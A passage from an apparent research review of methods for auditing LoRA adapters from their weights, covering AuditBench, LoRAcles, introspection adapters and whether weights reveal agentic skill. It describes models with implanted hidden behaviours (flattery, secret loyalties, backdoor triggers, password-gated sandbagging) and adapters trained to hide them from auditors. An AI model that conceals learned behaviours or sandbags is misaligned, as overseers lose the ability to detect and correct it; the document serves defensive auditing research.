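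A model's description of an adapter can sound right even if it is based on little from the weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) tested how well a general-purpose language model could interpret a network's weights without special training or tools. The evidence suggests that it named the network's classes largely from prior knowledge of public datasets. Any test of a model that describes weights in open-ended language therefore has to rule out good guessing.

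### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 56 language models with hidden behaviours for auditors to find. Each model is Llama 3.3 70B with an adapter that implants one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret geopolitical loyalties. Half of the adapters were trained on 3,000 conversations showing the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half were trained on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown the behaviour.

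Many of the resulting models described their behaviour when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained a second adapter to prevent this. They collected answers that gave the behaviour away and had another model rewrite them. In one version, the second adapter learned only from good examples, such as the rewritten answers. In the other, which used a method called KTO, it also learned to avoid the original answers. They then added the two adapters together. Combining two ways of implanting a behaviour with two ways of hiding it gave four models per behaviour. They also made a set based on Qwen3-14B.

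To compare auditing tools, Sheshadri and colleagues have an investigator model question each of the 56 models and list ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. Another model checks whether any guess is right. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The success rate rose to 58.0% with the best tool, in which a helper model writes many text openings for the audited model to continue.

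Models trained on documents were easier to audit than models trained on conversations. *svd on weight differences for model auditing*, a LessWrong post, describes a method that reduces each weight difference to its strongest direction, and the gap is even larger with this method. It succeeded on 85 to 98% of attempts with document-trained models. With conversation-trained models it succeeded on 18 to 38%, about what auditors achieve without it. An average over AuditBench can therefore combine very different success rates.

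### How a LoRAcle takes in an adapter

In *LoRAcles*, De Schamphelaere, Bauer and colleagues (2026) train language models that take an adapter's weights as input and answer questions about them. Although a full language model reads the weights, the method is still weight-only because the adapter is never attached to its base model.

The model card *LoRAcle* describes the steps for a version built on Qwen3-Coder-30B, a coding model with 48 layers. Each layer reads from and adds to a shared list of 2,048 numbers called the residual stream.

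1. For each of seven kinds of matrix in each layer, calculate the 16 strongest singular directions of the update. Use the input directions for matrices that read from the residual stream, and the output directions for those that write to it. This gives 16 × 48 × 7 = 5,376 directions of 2,048 numbers each.
2. Write a prompt with 5,376 placeholder question marks, ordered from the strongest directions to the weakest, followed by the reviewer's question.
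3. Run the reader, which is the same Qwen model with its own rank-256 adapter. At an early layer, add one direction to the activation at each placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖v̂

Here h is the activation, ‖h‖ is its length and v̂ is the singular direction scaled to length 1. The reader can use these directions without a separate translation step because they have the same 2,048 coordinates as its own activations. For the same reason, each reader works with only one base model.

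This format discards information that matters for capability. Scaling every direction to length 1 removes the singular values, which leaves the order of the directions but not their strengths. A barely trained adapter and a heavily trained one can therefore look identical if their directions are the same. The sign of the update is also lost, because the directions come from products such as BAAᵀBᵀ, which stay the same if every entry of B changes sign. As a result, an adapter and its exact reverse produce the same input.

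### Training on documents

Training a reader takes many adapters with known descriptions. De Schamphelaere and colleagues train each adapter on a small set of ordinary documents, then train the reader to answer questions about those documents. They call this self-supervised because the correct answers come from the documents, so nobody has to work out what each adapter does. In the project's *LoRAcles* dataset on Hugging Face, each adapter was trained on 1 to 22 documents. One was trained on advice about managing asthma, and the correct answer to a question about its training lists spotting triggers, preventing attacks and coping day to day.

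Training an adapter can take very little computation. Each adapter for the Qwen3-Coder version had 16 training steps. Performance rose smoothly with the number of adapters up to 100,000, though De Schamphelaere and colleagues say that using more may require changes to the method.

The Qwen3-Coder version also passed a test of whether it was just guessing from the question. Its developers gave it questions about 181 adapters that it had not seen in training and measured its loss on the correct answers, which is lower when the reader gives those answers a higher probability. The loss was 1.80 with the adapter's own directions, 2.49 with random numbers in their place and 2.68 with the directions of a different adapter. The gap between 1.80 and 2.68 means that the reader gave each correct word or word-part, on average, about 2.4 times as much probability with the right adapter's directions as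 with another adapter's. Another adapter's directions gave a higher loss than random numbers, so the reader was using the weights.

### How often LoRAcles are right

De Schamphelaere and colleagues say that LoRAcles are the best method so far on AuditBench. Model cards on Hugging Face give scores for individual versions on the Qwen3-14B models. *LoRAcle KL-distill N=11k* reports the effect of adding 11,000 adapters that each teach a persona. ceselder's *blessed_run_2* (2026) describes a version further trained by reinforcement learning, and ceselder's *Dynamic-rank LoRAcle (v2, rslora)* describes one trained on adapters of any rank from 1 to 32.

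| Version | Models with at least one right answer | Share of all answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | 51.8% | – |
| Documents and 11,000 personas | 72.8% | – |
| With reinforcement learning | 78.6% | 56.0% |
| Adapters of rank 1 to 32 | 48.2% | 13.1% |

In the last two rows, the reader answered six times for each model. The second column counts a model as solved if any of the six answers was right, but a reviewer would not know which answer to believe. The third column is closer to what a reviewer would experience. Even the best version was wrong 44% of the time.

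These scores are probably too high, because ceselder picked the reinforcement-learning version by comparing scores on the test sets. One of those sets measures how often the reader can name a backdoor's trigger. The chosen version scored 60% on it, and the final version, five training cycles later, scored 35%. The set contains only 20 backdoors, so the two versions differ by five backdoors.

Scores also depend on how the graders describe the true behaviour. ceselder warns in the card that loose paraphrases inflate scores by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5. The card also reports scores of 48.2% and 35.7% for the any-rank version in two different tests, although that version received 32 directions per matrix in both.

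In that second test, the reader found the behaviour in 8.9% of models when given only the strongest direction from each matrix, compared with 35.7% for 16 directions and 42.9% for 48. Hidden behaviours are evidently harder to read from a single direction than the subject of an image adapter, possibly because AuditBench adds a second adapter to hide the behaviour and some of the strongest directions may come from that adapter.

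De Schamphelaere and colleagues name two main faults. LoRAcles hallucinate fluent but false descriptions, and they currently report only the most salient changes. The Qwen3-Coder version tends to get the topic right but can attach a fact to the wrong name. The second fault may be worse for a hub, because an adapter could have a concealed skill as well as an ordinary one. If a LoRAcle described only the ordinary skill, it would be correct, and the reviewer would have no reason to look further.

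### Training the adapted model to describe itself

Two other methods train a second adapter so that the adapted model can answer questions about what it learned from the first. Both methods run the suspect adapter, so neither works from the weights alone. Unlike ordinary testing, they don't require anyone to find the inputs that bring out the behaviour.

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) call their version Diff Interpretation Tuning in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. They made 4,760 rank-one adapters, each of which makes a model bring up a certain topic, such as basketball, only when the message begins with a particular code. They trained the reporting adapter on 4,660 of these and tested it on the other 100. Another language model graded its answers from 1 to 5, and the average for Qwen3-4B was 4.76, compared with 1.21 without the reporting adapter. The reports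 stayed accurate when the trigger was an invisible character.

Goel and colleagues trained a separate reporting adapter to name the trigger, a three-digit code, but it got none of the 100 right on any of five base models. They suggest that producing a behaviour may be easier than working out the input that causes it.

Reporting adapters also failed on kinds of change they had not been trained on. Goel and colleagues trained another one on models that had learned invented news stories, where it scored 4.22. On the hidden topics it scored 1.22, no better than asking the model directly. The adapter trained on hidden topics scored 1.25 on the news stories.

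Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, used larger models and more varied training data to address this. They trained their main introspection adapter on about 600 adapted copies of Llama 3.3 70B, in six categories including quirks, backdoors and harmful roleplay. They then had another model grade the adapter's reports and trained the adapter further to prefer the accurate ones.

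With this adapter as a tool, the AuditBench investigator found the hidden behaviour in 59% of runs. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool, but their comparison apparently leaves out the 58.0% that Sheshadri and colleagues had earlier reported for their own tool. The real lead may therefore be about one percentage point.

The adapter's reports partly reflect its training categories. Shenoy and colleagues tested a version that had also trained on models that underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging. It reported sandbagging in 33.0% of its answers about two sandbagging models from the UK AI Security Institute, and in 15.8% of its answers about AuditBench models that do not sandbag. If answers were independent, asking ten questions would produce at least one false report for about 82% of the models that do not sandbag. The true reports typically described a password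 that restores normal performance, but the type of question and the form of the trigger came from the training examples, not from the two models' real behaviour.

Reports about harmful models became less accurate when Shenoy and colleagues added models with benign roles to the training data. The average share of correct answers on AuditBench fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. The researchers suspect that the reporting adapter learned to expect harmless behaviour.

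Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) found in *WaXup* that such reporting adapters memorise the models they are trained on. With 520 models based on Qwen3-14B, performance on AuditBench peaked after about 300 steps, when the adapter had trained on each model around 18 times, and then declined slightly. They created more training models by averaging the weights of two existing ones and combining their descriptions. This raised the share of correct answers by 4.7 points, from about 15% to 20%.

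### Costs and errors

| | LoRAcles | Diff Interpretation Tuning | Introspection Adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the suspect adapter | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adapters made for training | Up to 100,000 | 4,660 (topics) or 8,760 (news) | About 600 |
| Work per new adapter | SVD, then a long prompt to the reader | One short question | Dozens of short questions |
| Result on hidden behaviours | 56.0% of answers right (AuditBench, Qwen3-14B) | 4.76 out of 5 on topics, Qwen3-4B | 59% of investigations succeed (AuditBench, Llama 70B) |
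| Main errors | False details, and silence about weaker changes | Fails on unfamiliar kinds of change | False reports that resemble the training examples |

The results in the table are not directly comparable. An investigation succeeds if one of ten guesses is right, and Diff Interpretation Tuning has a score only on its own test. The closest comparison is on the Qwen3-14B version of AuditBench, where a LoRAcle was right in 56.0% of its answers and Boëlle and colleagues' reporting adapter in about 20%. But the questions and graders differed, and ceselder does not say how strictly the grader described the true behaviours. If the 56.0% includes the largest inflation that ceselder warns of, the strict figure would be about 22%.

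All three methods need a large collection of adapters for each base model, but they take little computation to apply afterwards. Asking an adapted model 50 short questions takes 50 model calls, while running one adapter through the household game ALFWorld takes up to 6,700. A LoRAcle may take more computation than self-reporting because its prompt contains thousands of placeholders. Its advantage is that the suspect adapter serves only as data. In the other two methods, that adapter helps produce the answer, which is a weakness because a developer can train a model not to reveal what it learned, as AuditBench's second adapters show.

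### Adapters for multi-step tasks

No published work appears to test any of these three methods on adapters trained for tool use or multi-step tasks. The nearest work is by Swadha and colleagues, who try to recover skill documents from adapters, including their ALFWorld adapters. The Qwen3-Coder LoRAcle is built on a programming model, but the adapters used to train it were trained on documents about topics and facts.

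Boëlle and colleagues tested how well reporting adapters describe ordinary language skills, using 987 tasks such as translating from Gujarati to Marathi. They scored the descriptions from 1 to 5, and the best averages for Gemma 3 1B were about 4.8. However, every test task had also appeared in training, through a different adapter trained on other examples of the same task. The reporting adapter therefore only had to recognise a familiar task, not describe a new one.

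None of this training teaches a reader to tell whether an adapter works, because the correct answers describe documents, tasks or implanted behaviours and never give a measured gain over the base model. For the ALFWorld adapter that lost every game requiring two objects, "it plays household games" would count as a good answer. A LoRAcle might report only the format of the commands if that were the most salient change. Boëlle and colleagues also expect difficulty with models trained by reinforcement learning, as agents often are.

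A developer could train a reader on measured gains by running each training adapter through a set of multi-step tasks and using the results as answers. The reader would also need the singular values and signs that the current format discards. Training on 100,000 adapters is practical because the answers come from the documents with almost no extra work, whereas measuring gains would require running every adapter through the tasks.

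## Can weights show that an adapter makes a model an agent?

Nobody appears to have published a reader trained on measured gains, or any classifier that separates adapters that make a model an agent from those that don't. Studies of other properties give only partial guidance. Rane (2026) tried to identify an adapter's training domain from its weights in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, but none of the five domains (medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text and stories) consisted of agent tasks. The closest evidence is from Swadha and colleagues, who ran skill-recovery experiments and examined the weights of three adapters that play ALFWorld.

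### How alike skill adapters are

Most of the adapters in Swadha and colleagues' first experiments came from a hypernetwork, a network that takes in a skill document and produces the weights of an adapter for that skill. They compared adapters using the cosine, which is 1 if two sets of updates point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. Across 20 adapters for different skills, the average cosine was 0.88.

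If every adapter has length 1 and consists of a shared part S plus its own part E, with the E parts perpendicular to S and to each other, then the cosine between two adapters is the squared length of S. By this estimate, the shared part accounts for 0.88 of an adapter's squared length and the skill, E, for the other 0.12 (0.122 before rounding). Swadha and colleagues measured the skill's share by subtracting the average adapter from each one, which left 11.6% of the squared length. The two figures agree, because the average of 20 adapters contains a twentieth of each E, and 0.122 × 19/20 is 0.116.

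The remainders were nearly unrelated to each other, so each skill has its own small component. The large component, S, may have little to do with skills, because one hypernetwork produced all these adapters and S could be what it always adds. A detector for agency would be easy to build if agentic adapters shared a large component that other adapters lacked, but this collection can't show whether they do.

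### Identifying a skill and recovering its instructions

The small component is enough to identify the skill. Swadha and colleagues subtracted the average adapter, then converted each adapter's strongest output directions into words. Of the top 40 words, 73% appeared in the adapter's own skill document, compared with 11% in other documents. They also trained an encoder on 10,500 skills to match adapters with documents, and it picked the right document from 237 candidates for all 37 test adapters.

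Recovering the instructions in the document was much harder. Swadha and colleagues trained a network to turn all of an adapter's weights into a soft prompt, a short list of numbers placed before a language model's input, and trained the language model to write the document from it. They measured how much this writer used the adapter with the adapter gap:

G = (1/|s|) × [log q(s | Δ(s)) − log q(s | Δ(s′))]

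Here s is the true document and |s| is its length in tokens. Δ(s) is its adapter, Δ(s′) is the adapter of a different skill, and q is the probability that the writer assigns to the true document. If q does not depend on the adapter, the gap is zero. Dividing the gap by ln 2, about 0.693, converts it to bits.

The soft-prompt writer's loss was 1.220 per token with the right adapter and 1.221 with a wrong one. Over a document of 1,000 tokens, that 0.001 gap is about 1.4 bits, which Swadha and colleagues round to one. Picking one of 237 candidates takes 7.9 bits. They describe all five versions they tried as passing on about one bit, although the largest gap, 0.006, is nearly nine bits over 1,000 tokens.

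The weights contained the information, since the encoder found it. The writer could also use it. When Swadha and colleagues trained the writer on only eight skills, it learned to depend on the adapter completely. When they trained it on thousands of skills, it almost ignored the adapter, even for skills in its training data, so overfitting does not explain the failure.

They compared these writers with one that used only retrieved text and with the Executing Writer, which runs the adapter along with a second small adapter trained to make the adapted model write out its own skill document.

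| Writer | Runs the adapter | Adapter gap | Key instructions recovered | With a wrong adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt | No | 0.006 or less | 21–23% | 23% |
| Keywords and retrieved lines | No | 0.127 | 22% | 2% |
| Executing Writer | Yes | 3.6 | 39–44% | 1% |

The soft-prompt writers also received the keywords and retrieved lines, which explains why they did equally well with a wrong soft prompt. The gap of 3.6 slightly overstates the Executing Writer's advantage, because a wrong adapter steers it towards another document. Compared with no adapter, the gap was 1.3 to 1.5, which is still about 2,000 bits per 1,000 tokens.

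A yes-or-no label for agency is at most one bit, so a weight-only classifier could succeed even if a weight-only writer fails. But the encoder's success isn't evidence that such a classifier would work, because an encoder can tell skills apart by their vocabulary.

### Stored text and learned behaviour

The Executing Writer's best results came from adapters that had learned the text of their documents. Swadha and colleagues distinguish these recitation adapters, which they trained to print a skill document, from behavioural adapters. To make a behavioural adapter, they put the document in the model's prompt, collected its answers, and trained the adapter to give the same answers without the document, so it never had to produce the document's text. Adapters trained on logs of an agent's work are behavioural in this sense.

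They made both recitation and behavioural adapters for 41 skills from SkillsBench, a public collection. From rank-64 recitation adapters, the Executing Writer recovered 90 to 93% of the instructions in prose. From behavioural adapters it recovered 1 to 2%. That is less than the 8% it recovered with a wrong adapter, a score that reflects phrases many skill documents share. In a smaller experiment, a writer trained on 45 behavioural adapters memorised its training documents and recovered 7% on eight new skills.

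On 323 test tasks, the behavioural adapters nevertheless gave the model 47 to 58% of the improvement it got from having the document in its prompt. An adapter can therefore confer a skill that neither writer can describe, even when the writer runs the adapter.

Swadha and colleagues then gave a language-model agent access to the base and adapted models. The agent played games with both, compared their choices and wrote a skill document from the differences. Documents written from the ALFWorld adapter raised the base model's success rate from 25% to 58%, but documents written by an agent given an adapter for another task raised it to 52%. In a longer procedure, where the agent could revise its drafts after seeing how many games the base model won with them, agents without an adapter did as well as agents with one (67% and 65%).

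The ALFWorld adapter mostly produces sensible household behaviour, which a capable writer can guess. Having the right adapter mattered more when the behaviour was arbitrary. For example, one adapter converted Docker commands into configuration files with particular conventions. Documents written from this adapter gave an exact match on 21% of tests, while documents written from a wrong adapter gave none. Any test of a method for inferring agency from weights therefore needs a wrong-adapter control, because a plausible description of an agent may not depend on the weights at all.

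### The weights of three household-game adapters

The ALFWorld adapter is the best-studied adapter that turns a model into an agent, raising the share of test games won from about 25% to 81%. To test whether a specific behaviour leaves a readable mark in the weights, Swadha and colleagues trained two more adapters on the same games, each with one odd habit added. One makes the model type "inventory" just before the winning move, and the other makes it type "look" right after it first picks something up. The adapted models won while following the habit in 87% and 85% of test games, while the base model never did.

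The weight-only reading produced a ranked list of words for each of the strongest singular directions of the matrices that write to the residual stream. "Inventory" came first in at least one list for the adapter with the inventory habit, but also for the ordinary ALFWorld adapter. Most of the game's commands came first in at least one list for each of the three adapters. Subtracting the average of the three did not fix this.

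The number of lists is part of the problem. The model has 28 layers with two such matrices each, and a rank-16 adapter has up to 16 directions per matrix. Each direction can point either way, so there are up to 1,792 lists. Searching that many lists for a word's best position will turn up any word that is common in the training games.

Running the adapters gave a clearer answer. Swadha and colleagues recorded how much each adapter changed the model's activations at 200 points in the games, and again subtracted the average of the three. "Inventory" then ranked first at one layer for its own adapter and 447th and 5,113th for the other two. "Look" ranked first for its own adapter and 222nd and 4,400th for the others. They picked the layers after seeing the results, so the separation looks cleaner than it would be in practice. The agents that could run the adapters identified the right habit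 in 10 of 12 sessions.

All three adapters produce agents, so none of this tests whether weights can show that an adapter makes a model an agent. A list of household commands suggests that an adapter was trained on household games, but an adapter trained on descriptions of the same games might produce similar words.

A further experiment shows where the ability sits. Swadha and colleagues kept only part of the "inventory" adapter and had the model play 60 development games:

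| Part of the adapter kept | Games won | Games won with the habit |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 90% | 90% |
| Feed-forward matrices | 92% | 92% |
| Attention matrices | 77% | 7% |
| Layers 0–8 | 48% | 0% |
| Layers 9–18 | 83% | 52% |
| Layers 19–27 | 50% | 48% |

The base model won only 10 to 16% of development games, so each part of the adapter greatly improved its play on its own. The ability is therefore not confined to one part. A detector such as PEFTGuard, which examines only attention matrices, would still have access to weights that produce good play, but it would probably miss the habit.

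### Agency is not a topic

An adapter's subject or backdoor shows up in its weights because the training examples call for similar outputs. Agent tasks such as household games, travel booking and breaking into computers have few words or outputs in common, so if their adapters share anything in their weights, it is more likely to be a general tendency to take actions.

There is some evidence that models represent readiness to call tools compactly. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026), Gong, Han and colleagues wrote pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb, such as "write" and "discuss". Qwen3-8B called a tool for "write" requests and replied in text to "discuss" requests. They averaged the difference between the activations at layer 24 to get a "tool-call vector". Adding it to the "discuss" activations made the model call a tool every time, and subtracting it from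 the "write" activations stopped every call.

The vector also worked for web searches, database queries and sending email. In long customer-service conversations with many tools, adding the vector made the model call a tool at 70% of the points where it would otherwise have replied in text. Gong and colleagues found similar vectors in six other models, though they worked less reliably in Granite. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) reports a comparable direction, extracted with three tools, that also affected the use of six others.

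An auditor could use such a vector to examine an adapter without running it. The auditor would run the base model once to find the vector, scale it to length 1 and call it m. For each matrix that writes to the residual stream, the auditor would then calculate

mᵀΔW = (mᵀB)A

The length of the result is the largest push along m that the update can give to an input of length 1. The single-direction update from earlier has the rows (2.4, 3.2) and (1.8, 2.4). If m is (0.8, 0.6), the result is (3, 4), which has length 5. If m is (0.6, −0.8), the result is (0, 0), so the update can't affect tool calling through this direction. Nobody appears to have tried this on tool-use adapters.

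The length doesn't show whether the adapter makes tool calls more or less common, because that depends on the input. Gong and colleagues also studied only whether a model calls a tool, not whether the call is appropriate or completes a task. Qwen3-8B already calls tools readily without an adapter. It called one almost every time when the prompt contained only instructions on the format of a tool call, and almost never when Gong and colleagues removed those instructions. An adapter could make this model a much better agent by improving its choice of actions without changing how readily it acts.

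### Format or ability?

An adapter can also raise a model's success rate by teaching it to write commands correctly. Swadha and colleagues gave the skill documents from their ALFWorld experiments to models that can't load the adapter. One document raised the share of games won from 5% to 55% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 2% to 66% for Qwen3.5-4B. Both models had failed mainly because they typed invalid commands, and any of the documents corrected this. They evidently already had much of the ability but didn't know the command format.

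A very small update can be enough to unlock an ability. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train 13 parameters (26 bytes), and a Qwen2.5 model with them scored 91% on the school mathematics test GSM8K. Training on worked examples needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same score. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) similarly argues that training a reasoning model mostly teaches it when to use abilities it already has. If the same is true of agents, the size of an update is a poor guide to how much it improves the model.

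Format isn't always the whole explanation. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) identified the tool a request needed from the activations of raw Gemma and Llama models, even though those models often failed to name it. Giving Gemma the start of a correctly formatted answer didn't help. But the activations may reflect only the topic of the request, because a program that saw only the request's text identified the tool about as well.

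Changing the names of the commands separates the two explanations. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, fine-tuned four models on logs of successful agents. They then tested them with the original commands and with new names for the same commands, either synonyms or meaningless symbols. The prompt explained what each command did. These are the success rates on ALFWorld, with the two kinds of new names averaged:

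| Model | Original names: before → after training | New names: before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 7.5% → 30.5% | 6.0% → 7.5% |
| Gemma3-12B | 22.5% → 46.0% | 26.0% → 22.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.0% → 51.0% | 49.5% → 37.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50.5% → 55.0% | 47.0% → 40.0% |

With new names, the gain almost disappeared for the smallest model and turned into a loss for the other three. Gu and colleagues say that training often leaves models somewhat better even with new names, but this did not happen on ALFWorld. The untrained models handled the new names well, so the names did not make the games harder.

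Whether such training makes a model an agent depends on the software its users connect it to. The model becomes a better agent in software that uses the commands from training, but may become a worse one in other software. A classifier that uses only the weights would have to predict both results from the same file.

### One adapter, several possible labels

Training on the same logs improved Gemma3-4B by 23 points on the original game and Qwen3-8B by only 5, because Qwen3-8B was already much better at it. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) reports that training on two public tool-use datasets, ToolLLM and ToolACE, made instruction-tuned Qwen3 models much worse on most benchmarks. In *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025), a base model with extra pre-training on agent data scored about 6% higher than the ordinary version after both had the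 same further training, and this held for each of the three datasets used.

The raw and instruction-tuned versions of a model normally have matrices of the same shape, so an adapter made for one will usually load on the other. The configuration file may not record which one the maker used. The adapter might turn one version into an agent and damage the other, but a classifier that receives only the update matrices must give it the same score for both.

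The surrounding software can also change the label. Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, trained adapters on logs of Qwen3.5 models planning trips with search tools. They tested each adapter in two harnesses, meaning the prompts, tools and control code around the model. A program scored the plans from 0 to 1 on 72 tasks not used in training. One adapter raised the larger model's score from 0.323 to 0.454 in the original harness but gave no clear gain in an improved one, where the model scored 0.442 without it and 0.449 with it. Tian and colleagues measured those last two scores on different nights, which can shift results by up to 0.05, but that is too little to hide a gain of 0.13.

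Whether an adapter counts as making a model an agent also depends on the baseline. Putting three example games in the prompt gave the bare model most of the ALFWorld adapter's advantage. Swadha and colleagues also trained a tool-calling adapter that raised Qwen3.5-4B from 14.0% to 89.5% on 200 tests, while no skill document in the prompt brought the model above 40%. A label based on the gain over a well-prompted model would count the tool-calling adapter as strongly agentic and the ALFWorld adapter as marginal.

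Measurement error makes adapters near any threshold hard to label. Suppose an adapter counts as making a model an agent if it raises the ALFWorld success rate by 20 points, from 25% to 45%. With 134 test games, an adapter whose true success rate is 45% could easily score anywhere from 37% to 53%, so labels for adapters in that range would depend partly on luck. Tian and colleagues ran every configuration four times on their planning tasks and treated differences below 0.035 as noise.

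Measuring an adapter's loss cannot replace testing it on the tasks, because an adapter with a higher loss can be the better agent. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) trained adapters on ALFWorld and on ScienceWorld, a game of simulated science experiments, and reports that task success often kept improving after validation loss had begun to rise.

### The missing experiment

A convincing test needs adapters that differ in agency and in as little else as possible. One base model and one harness would stay fixed throughout. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a reasonable choice, because Swadha and colleagues' results on it provide a reference point. The researchers would choose about five families of multi-step tasks that a program can score, such as ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, online shopping, travel planning and database work, and train four populations of adapters for each:

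| Population | Training data | Shortcut it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Full logs | Successful multi-step logs | – |
| Shuffled logs | The same logs, with the results of actions swapped between tasks | Recognising the commands and their format |
| Single steps | One request and one correct command | Recognising tool calls |
| Topic only | Questions and answers about the same rooms, products or trips | Recognising the subject |

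Tian and colleagues have already used a control like the shuffled logs. They trained an adapter on logs with shuffled answers, and it scored 0.16 to 0.23 below the base model. Because this control damages the model, a classifier might learn to detect damage. The single-step and topic-only adapters should do little harm and would expose that mistake.

The researchers would draw the rank, learning rate, optimiser, length of training and choice of matrices at random from the same ranges for all four populations. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) reports that the training objective accounts for the main difference between adapters' weights, so the type of training matters too. If all the agentic adapters came from reinforcement learning and all the others from worked examples, a classifier could separate them by detecting only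 the training method. Reinforcement learning also works on single-step tasks, so the comparison adapters can include it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that auditing results on models from one kind of training often failed to carry over to models from another, which is another reason to vary the type of training.

Random recipes would also produce some full-log adapters that fail because of a bad learning rate or too little training. Those failures would be the best comparison for the successes, because both were trained on the same kind of data.

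To label each adapter, the researchers would have it attempt test tasks from all five families, once with the original commands and once with new names for them. They would record its gain over the bare model and over a well-prompted one. A gain only in the adapter's own family is a narrow skill, while gains in families it never trained on come closer to agency as a general disposition. The meta-classifier should predict the size of the gain, so that anyone could apply their own threshold without retraining it.

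Testing 50 adapters from each population in each family means testing 1,000 adapters. If every test set takes at most 6,700 model calls, as ALFWorld's does, running ten sets per adapter takes at most 67 million calls. That is a tenth of the calls needed to run 100,000 adapters through ALFWorld alone. The researchers could reduce the total by running 30 tasks first, and the rest only when the result falls near a likely threshold.

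Testing for a general signature would mean training the classifier on four families and testing it on the fifth, rotating through all five. Rane similarly held out training domains. On unfamiliar datasets, a classifier that received summary statistics of the weights was right 42% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing and 64% for a classifier that used the adapted models' replies. The comparison should therefore include a short run of each adapter on a few dozen prompts, because a hub has no reason to prefer weights if a brief test works better. It should also include a classifier that receives only the recipe and the size of the update.

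Separating full-log adapters from topic-only ones would show only that a classifier can detect training on agent logs. It is harder and more relevant to separate full-log adapters that improved the model from those that did not, in a family the classifier was not trained on. With 25 successes and 25 failures in one family, a classifier guessing at random could reach an AUROC of about 0.66 by luck, so the researchers should pool results from all five families, which lowers that to about 0.57.

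The same 1,000 adapters could also serve as the harmless examples for proxy supervision of more dangerous agents.

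## Do the classifiers work on adapters unlike those they were trained on?

Most of the high scores so far come from tests in which one team trained all the adapters, using one script and a few sources of data, then held some out. Adapters uploaded to a hub come from thousands of people who chose their scripts and data separately, so a classifier's score on held-out adapters is weak evidence of how well it would do on uploaded ones.

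Africa and colleagues surveyed 63,288 uploaded image adapters and found that they varied widely. Among adapters whose rank they could determine, 47% had rank 16, 18% had rank 4 and 15% had rank 32. About 64% changed both attention matrices and other layers, 13% changed only attention matrices, and 21% changed no attention matrices. About 69% were for FLUX models, 19% for SDXL and 4% for Stable Diffusion 1.5. One training program produced 45% of the adapters and another produced 21%.

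Africa and colleagues' main benchmark covers a small part of this range. Its adapters are for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and have rank 8, 16 or 32, which leaves out about a third of the ranks in the survey. The detector examines cross-attention matrices, which a fifth of the uploads lack. A hub could train a second detector for those uploads, since the other layers identified the subject just as well in a test on 120 adapters. But half of the uploads with detailed records also changed the text encoder, the part that converts a prompt into numbers, and they did not test their method on that part. They also list stacked adapters and repeated fine-tuning as untested.

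### A new seed or a new dataset

Rane's experiment shows how far a score can fall when the test changes but the adapters don't. Rane trained 36 adapters for Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, using two random seeds for each of 18 public datasets in the five domains listed earlier. All the adapters had rank 16, and almost all had the same amount of training text. Rane fixed the prompts, test splits and scoring script before training any adapters.

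A separate logistic regression used each of three descriptions of an adapter:

- **Weight statistics:** 48 numbers, including the size of the updates in different parts of the network, how that size changes with depth, and the average pattern of the eight largest singular values.
- **Activations:** 78 numbers that summarise each layer's activity while the adapted model processes 200 neutral prompts, such as "Describe your morning routine."
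- **Generated replies:** 455 numbers that summarise the model's replies to the same prompts, including their length, vocabulary and meaning.

In the easier test, Rane trained the classifier on one adapter from each dataset and tested whether it could match each remaining adapter to its dataset. In the harder test, Rane removed both adapters for one dataset, trained the classifier on the other 34, and tested whether it could predict the domain of the two removed adapters. Rane repeated this for all 18 datasets.

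| Classifier received | Which dataset, new seed | Which domain, new dataset | 95% range for the domain score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight statistics | 100% | 41.7% | 19–64% |
| Activations | 100% | 61.1% | 42–81% |
| Generated replies | 94.4% | 63.9% | 42–86% |
| Guessing | 5.6% | 20% | – |

The ranges are wide because there are only 18 datasets, and two adapters from the same dataset are not independent evidence. The range for weight statistics includes 20%, so the experiment does not show that they work on new datasets at all. The ranges also overlap, so the order of the three methods is tentative. Adding a third adapter per dataset, trained on a fresh sample of its text, left the domain scores almost unchanged at 40.7%, 64.8% and 63.0%.

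Rane had predicted the opposite order, with weights first and replies last. The most likely explanation is that the 48 statistics leave out the singular directions, which Africa and colleagues found to be the most useful part of the weights. A classifier that used those directions might close the gap, but nobody appears to have tried this on Rane's adapters.

An early pilot scored 100% on the domain question because it held out random seeds but not datasets. A check with shuffled labels showed that the classifier was recognising each dataset and repeating its domain label. Many of the studies in earlier sections could have the same undetected flaw, because their training and test data often include adapters from the same dataset.

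Collecting the replies takes only 200 short model calls per adapter, and the score stayed at 63.9% when Rane used only their text, without the model's word probabilities. However, neutral prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger for a hidden behaviour, so the replies could miss it.

### A new rank or training method

Rane also trained ten adapters at ranks 8 and 64 on one dataset from each domain. The classifiers had seen only rank-16 adapters from other datasets. They identified the domain of three of the ten from weight statistics, six from activations and eight from replies, compared with two expected from guessing. The weight classifier labelled all five rank-64 adapters as medical, since the size of an update and its singular values change with the rank.

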